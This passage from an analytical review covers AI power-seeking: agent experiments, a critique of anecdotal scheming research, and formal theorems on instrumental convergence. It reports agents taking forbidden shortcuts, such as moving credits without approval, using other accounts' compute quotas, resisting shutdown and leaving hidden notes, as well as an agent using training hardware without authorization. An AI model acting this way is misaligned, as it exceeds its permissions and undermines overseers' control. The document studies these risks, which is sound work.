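*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which varies whether taking a resource helps. Ten models were given seven computer-based work tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it can submit a job through an account with a higher computing quota than its own. Other shortcuts involve resisting shutdown or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

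Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. The most informative comparisons change one condition at a time. The second and third counts below are derived from the reported percentage differences.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
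| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 of 210 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 of 210 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |

When the shortcut was permitted but useless, agents almost never took it, which counts against the persistence claim for these models. By contrast, the small OpenAI model picked up a useless key in 17% of maze runs. Agents took forbidden shortcuts most often when they could not finish the task otherwise. In 74 of the 83 cases that the transcripts clearly supported, they had tried the official procedure first. This pattern fits a drive to complete the task better than a general preference for control.

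*SysAdmin* (2026) reports a similarly low rate of power-seeking, 1.82% across all its models and conditions. A language model judged the runs. To test whether it could detect power-seeking, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. It also flagged 11 benign runs, so the true rate may be even lower.

These rates come from tests, and rare behaviour can still occur in practice. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Alibaba team behind an agent called ROME, confirms that the agent used training hardware for an unauthorized purpose that was neither requested nor needed for its tasks. The team attributes this to reinforcement learning, but its account includes no rates, no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, and no evidence that the behaviour raised the agent's reward. The agent might have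 copied the behaviour from its training text, found it by chance while trying out tools, or repeated it because it happened to accompany success.

### What ape-language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to handle evidence of the kind the ROME incident provides carefully. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

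A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. But researchers in the field tended to record impressive combinations without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

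Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good reason. For example, a study of models that cheat at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model that is bad at chess will also make them.

Some studies of resource seeking have the same faults. Masumori and Ikegami quote an agent that said, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." They had prompted the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so they had partly requested the statement of a motive. In one InstrumentalEval scenario, a model is asked for its plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that responds with a covert plan may just be answering the question, much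 as Nim responded to his trainers' cues. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid much of this problem, because their prompts never mention the shortcut and the version in which it is useless shows how often agents take it for no benefit.

One objection is that a single case matters if the possible harm is severe. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one bad call. A player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a repeated pattern can show which.

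People can make the same mistake when they watch videos of game agents. A hider dragging a ramp into its fort looks like a person hiding a ladder from burglars, and viewers mostly see clips that the researchers selected. The closest parallel to "water bird" is probably the XLand agent walking up a slab it had just frozen, since nobody reported how often agents freeze slabs to no purpose. Designers can also cue agents unintentionally through what they put in the arena.

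The best reply is that the main results on game agents don't depend on videos. The hiders had no human text to imitate and no prompt to follow. Baker's team, like Leibo and colleagues with the game Gathering, counted what the agents did and changed the conditions to see how their behaviour changed. This method is much closer to Terrace's than to that of the researchers he criticised.

Terrace argued that Nim signed because signing brought food. If so, Nim wasn't using language, and the original claim failed. The equivalent explanation for the hiders is that they lock ramps because locking has brought reward. That is the discovery claim itself, so the criticism doesn't refute it. But the criticism does undermine any inference from the footage that the hiders want control.

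## When control of resources pays across many goals: the formal results

Of the environments discussed so far, only XLand had enough goals to test whether controlling resources helps with many of them, and its designers did not count how often it did. Mathematicians can instead fix an environment and count the goals for which a given action would be best. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this kind. Its theorems are narrower than the summary people sometimes give, that most goals lead to power-seeking, and what they show depends heavily on the definitions of "power" and "most".

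### Power as average prospects

The theory starts from a Markov decision process without rewards, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The theory considers different goals in the same environment.

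Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent with goal $R$ can collect starting from $s$, and $\mathbb E$ averages this over goals drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

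Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4, and each extra option adds less than the one before.

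POWER in this sense is only the ability to do well at whatever goal an agent turns out to have. It need not involve control over anyone else, and as Thorstad points out, an agent could seek it to benefit humanity.

### Counting the goals that favour a tool

In a hypothetical example, an agent can pick up a tool or ignore it. With the tool, it can reach any of three end states, and without it, only a fourth state. It stays in whichever one it reaches. If each goal assigns the four states independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the tool is worth taking for 3/4 of goals.

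Turner and colleagues' result doesn't require the uniform distribution. Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four end states. These values can be shuffled among the states in 24 ways. The agent should ignore the tool in the 6 shuffles that give the fourth state the 10, and take it in the other 18. The full set of shuffles of any goal is called its orbit. "Most goals favour the tool" means that in every orbit, at least as many shuffles favour taking the tool as favour ignoring it.

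The theorems apply only when the environment has a certain symmetry. The options that follow one action must contain a copy of the options that follow the other, so that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. The same swap turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

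One version of the result holds for every discount factor, but it requires the two sets of options to match step by step, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. A second version applies to many more environments, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so only the states where they end up matter. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player that walks into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player that avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

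"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. It conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The paper states that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What a cost does to the count

So far the tool has been free. Suppose that taking it costs $c$, on the same scale as the values of the end states. The best of the three states that need the tool has value $m$ with probability density $3m^2$, and the agent should take the tool if the fourth state is worth less than $m-c$. The share of goals that favour taking it is

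$$\int_c^1 (m-c)\,3m^2\,dm=\frac34-c+\frac{c^4}{4}.$$

At $c=0.3$ the share is about 45%, and it falls below half once $c$ exceeds roughly 0.25. If the tool opens $n$ end states instead of three, the share is $\frac{n}{n+1}-c+\frac{c^{n+1}}{n+1}$.

| End states the tool opens | Free | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 45% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 61% | 41% |
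| 100 | 99% | 89% | 69% | 49% |

The share never exceeds $1-c$, however many options the tool opens, because no end state is worth more than 1.

The same formula gives $B(\varepsilon)$, the measure of breadth suggested for XLand. A free tool is worth more than 0.3 for only 45% of goals. A headline figure of 75% includes many goals for which the tool would help very little.

In hide-and-seek, the designers set no penalty for locking and the hiders did it before scoring began, so $c$ was close to zero, the end of the table where control looks most attractive. If the same work had kept a hider in view for 43 of the rewarded steps, the team would have lost 86 points, about 0.3 of the 288 points between the worst and best possible scores.

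The orbit argument can fail when choosing the tool reduces the agent's reward by some amount $c$. If the shuffled values are instead 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7, and $c$ is 0.4, the tool is a bad choice in all 24 cases, because the end states differ in value by at most 0.3. The average-reward theorem avoids this problem by assuming an agent that cares only about its average reward over an infinite future. A one-off loss doesn't change that average, so $c$ is effectively zero. That may be a fair approximation for a system planning over centuries, but not for a short round of hide-and-seek.

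Delay can also make an action suboptimal for most goals, even when it brings more power on average. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between a position with access to three end states and one with access to only two of them. The first position has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but moving there is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

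### Why rivals change the question

These results all concern a single agent acting in its environment. Hide-and-seek has two teams with exactly opposed scores, and in such a game a team can benefit from denying resources to its opponent even if controlling resources is not useful across many goals.

Let $u(x,y)$ be the hiders' score when they follow strategy $x$ and the seekers follow strategy $y$. The best score the hiders can guarantee is

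$$v(Y)=\max_x\,\min_{y\in Y}\,u(x,y),$$

where $Y$ is the set of strategies open to the seekers. Now remove from $Y$ every strategy that uses a ramp. The minimum is over a smaller set, so it stays the same or rises, and $v$ can't fall. Taking away a rival's options never hurts in a zero-sum game, and it helps whenever the rival depended on them. The argument used only one goal. A game with two opposed goals therefore can't show by itself that many different goals call for the same means, however eagerly its players lock things up.

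In the tool example, suppose whoever holds the tool can choose any of the four end states for both players. The first player knows the second player's goal. If the first player leaves the tool, the second player takes it and chooses its own favourite end state.

| The second player's goal | Taking a free tool is worthwhile | Taking it at a cost of 0.3 is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No second player | 75% of goals | 45% |
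| Unrelated to the first player's | 75% | 45% |
| Exactly opposed | 100% | 92% |
| Identical | 0% | 0% |

The free tool is worth taking against an exactly opposed rival, whatever the first player wants, but taking it is pointless with a partner who has the same goal. An unrelated player doesn't change the share of cases in which the tool is worth taking, because that player's choice is effectively random from the first player's point of view. But the reasons for taking the tool do change. In 3 out of 16 cases with an unrelated player, the first player most wants the end state that doesn't need the tool, and takes the tool only to stop the other player from choosing something else.

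In hide-and-seek, the two sides' goals are exactly opposed. The claim that controlling resources helps with many different goals depends much more on the case where agents' goals are unrelated, since most people's goals are neither opposed nor identical.

### Two agents in a maze

Stavrianos, who worked with Turner on an early extension of the theory to several agents, described an intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources, but wrote that it was unclear how to formalise it. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) tried to measure something similar by computing POWER for two agents in small grid worlds.

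One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze those policies and let the AI learn its best response to each. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. The researchers draw the two agents' goals independently, then calculate how much POWER each agent has in every joint position.

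The experiment used a maze of 31 cells, which gives $31\times31=961$ joint positions for two agents, and correlated the agents' POWER across them. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent's prospects tend to be bad for the other's. The experiment then added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so an agent could block a corridor.

| Planning horizon | Agents can pass through each other | Agents cannot share a cell |
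|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the goals were unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Blocking increased the conflict between far-sighted agents but reduced it between short-sighted ones, because both short-sighted agents lost options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. The AI agent had the most POWER when it was two steps from trapping the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had unusually little there. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

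The trap resembles the hiders' trick of fencing seekers into a corner, but here it has value on average across many goals, which comes closer to supporting the breadth claim. The result is still a calculation of the position's value, and the researchers don't report for how many goals the AI would block the corridor.

The way goals were sampled also created some of the conflict. Each *joint* position had its own random reward, so when the AI moves one cell, the human agent faces a different set of rewards. This alone gives each agent a reason to care where the other stands. Two people who want coffee from different shops would have no such reason. One could test this by making each agent's reward depend only on its own cell and checking whether the negative correlations persist when the agents can walk through each other. I expect them to vanish, since neither agent could then affect the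 other. The far-sighted blocking effect might well remain.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, as the long delays in hide-and-seek showed. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as the reward function given to a training algorithm, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swapping parts of the setting changes its choice from the first set to the second.

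If $n$ different swaps do this, and no two of them lead to the same new setting, then every setting that selects the first set has at least $n$ counterparts that select the second. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the settings that favour either set then favour the second. One example in the paper is a Pac-Man player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. The player doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep it alive. A player that walks into the ghost whatever its setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

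The condition is so weak that the result can be less impressive than it sounds. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first actions. Turner and Tadepalli show that, for most reward functions, an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will not move down. By the same count, it will usually not jump, but neither tendency means that the agent is seeking anything. The count is relevant to power only when the outcomes in the larger group have something important in common, such as requiring the agent to stay alive or hold a tool.

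Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. This seems right, because a training run can't be retargeted towards behaviour it never finds, such as ramp defence in OpenAI's small-batch runs. Turner and colleagues had earlier made a similar point with an extreme example. One route leads to two end states that are easy to reach. The other leads to three, but two of those each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. In theory the second route offers more power, but an agent that learns by trial and error would do better to take the first.

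### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't draw goals at random, and they reject agents that behave badly in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this. They assume that the agent has learned a reward function chosen at random from all those for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

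Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards gives another goal compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar take a compatible goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can revisit. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly, so after the swap it prefers to avoid shutdown. If there are $n$ such revisitable states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

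A state counts towards $n$ only if its expected discounted number of visits exceeds 1. For example, an agent that reaches a state at step 10 and stays there makes $\gamma^9/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits, which is about 3.9 when $\gamma=0.9$ but only 0.004 when $\gamma=0.5$. More states can therefore count for a far-sighted agent, which gives it more reasons to keep operating.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training. The assumption about negative rewards matters a good deal, because if continuing to run used up something the agent valued at every step, shutting down could be the better choice for many more goals.

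The hardest assumption to accept is that training picks a goal at random from all those compatible with the training data. In CoinRun, the paper's own example, the data fitted countless goals, including ones that assign arbitrary values to every unseen position, yet the agents learned the simple rule of running to the end. Neural networks seem to favour simple goals over typical members of the compatible set, so counting the goals in that set may do little to predict which one training will produce.

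Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes another way training could lead to resource seeking, in which agents trained together on a broad range of tasks come to value staying alive and gaining resources because these were correlated with success. Turner calls the scenario "implausibly specific" and offers it only as an illustration. It is a large-scale version of the persistence claim and doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. The theorems neither support nor exclude it, since they don't model how agents acquire their values.

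### Agents that can run out of resources

Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of both goals and situations. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) kept the goal fixed and varied the situation. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and can earn nothing more.

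In one example, an AI assistant can ask a vague question, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. The rewards represent the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves when the running total reaches zero.

| Choice | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
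| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column differs because an agent with 10 points can't lose more than 10. The extreme answer becomes the agent's best choice, although it is worse for the user on average. Increasing the penalty for a disaster changes nothing, since the agent would still lose at most 10 points.

The same agent tends to choose whatever keeps it running when its horizon is long and its budget is small, but it picks the action with the highest average reward when its budget is large enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of all three patterns. A reserve is therefore worth protecting when it is small and much future reward depends on it, and matters less for survival once it is large. This fits the farmers in Fruit Market, who learned to carry spare fruit when hunger threatened them. A single figure for how often goals favour a reserve would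 therefore hide large differences between situations.

These results are still about perfectly rational agents with one resource and full knowledge of the odds. They describe what a trained agent could gain by learning these habits, which relates to $\Delta$, but not whether it would learn them.

### How much power-seeking the mathematics can predict

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the idea. Earlier theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time, which already restricts its goals. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which the agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in a final outcome. The agent can rank the outcomes in any way, and Tarsney represents ignorance of its ranking with a random utility function that treats no outcome as special. Power is then a convergent goal under several definitions,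 though to different degrees.

Tarsney also proves a result that limits the use of this one. No convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, so in many situations one can't say which choice brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. In an invented example, one choice guarantees the agent its pick of two outcomes, while the other depends on a coin flip that either gives it a pick from five further outcomes or leaves it with a single eighth outcome.

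The gamble is better for six of the eight goals that consist only of reaching one particular outcome, and the certain choice is better for the other two. For the eight goals that consist only of avoiding one particular outcome, the certain choice is better for one, and the two options are equally good for the other seven. Whether the gamble offers "more power" therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

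The difficulty shrinks if one of the options is absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can't do better, whatever it wants, and Tarsney argues that convergence is most predictive in such cases. This agrees with Bostrom, whose clearest case was a superintelligence without rivals. But the cases with the strongest predictions are also the furthest from the experiments, where agents chose between a few boxes and ramps. What an agent gives up to gain power also still matters. In the tool example, the share could not exceed $1-c$ even with unlimited options.

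Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires, but reaches the less alarming conclusion that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that disempowering people would preserve them, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

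A defender of convergence can answer that an agent with control over people could still choose to leave them alone, whereas an agent without control has no other choice. This answer works if the agent loses nothing by taking control and can reverse it. If taking control would provoke resistance or destroy what made people useful, the attempt removes some options, and Gallow's doubt remains. Tarsney replies more modestly that Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that existing arguments for convergent power-seeking fall short, which doesn't show that it doesn't occur.

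### What would help a goal and what an agent will pursue

Thorstad separates two statements that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. The breadth claim is a version of the first statement, so it could be true of nearly every goal without establishing what agents will do.

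The best reply is that the distinction matters less for agents with very simple rewards. Nothing in a hider's score counts against locking a ramp, so it will lock the ramp if doing so helps and training finds that strategy. Language models are different because developers train them to act within their permissions as well as to succeed. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took a useful shortcut much less often when it was forbidden, which supports Thorstad, though they still sometimes took it.

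Seeking some power is also very different from seeking all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that no theorem comes close to a proof that agents would do this.

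Thorstad's objection to the counting itself is more damaging. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the tool example, splitting the fourth end state into nine would cut the share of goals that favour the tool from 75% to $3/(3+9)=25\%$, even though nothing important has changed.

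Defenders can reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so those states should count as one. Thorstad grants that this is plausible, but notes that it abandons the kind of state-counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive. I think the reply can be repaired, though the repair has a drawback.

Defenders would have to show that avoiding shutdown leaves open more outcomes that differ in ways agents care about. This is plausible, but it depends on the world and on agents' values, so the symmetry of a diagram can't establish it.

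Thorstad also questions whether shuffled goals are relevant to real ones. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling can swap those values, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of shuffles that favour a life of crime, but it doesn't make such a life more likely, because an agent acts on the goal it has.

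Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function applies when we have no other information, but that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They worried that good rewards may be hard to specify. How hard depends on what training does to an agent's goals, and Krakovna and Kramar could address that only by assuming the goals are drawn at random.
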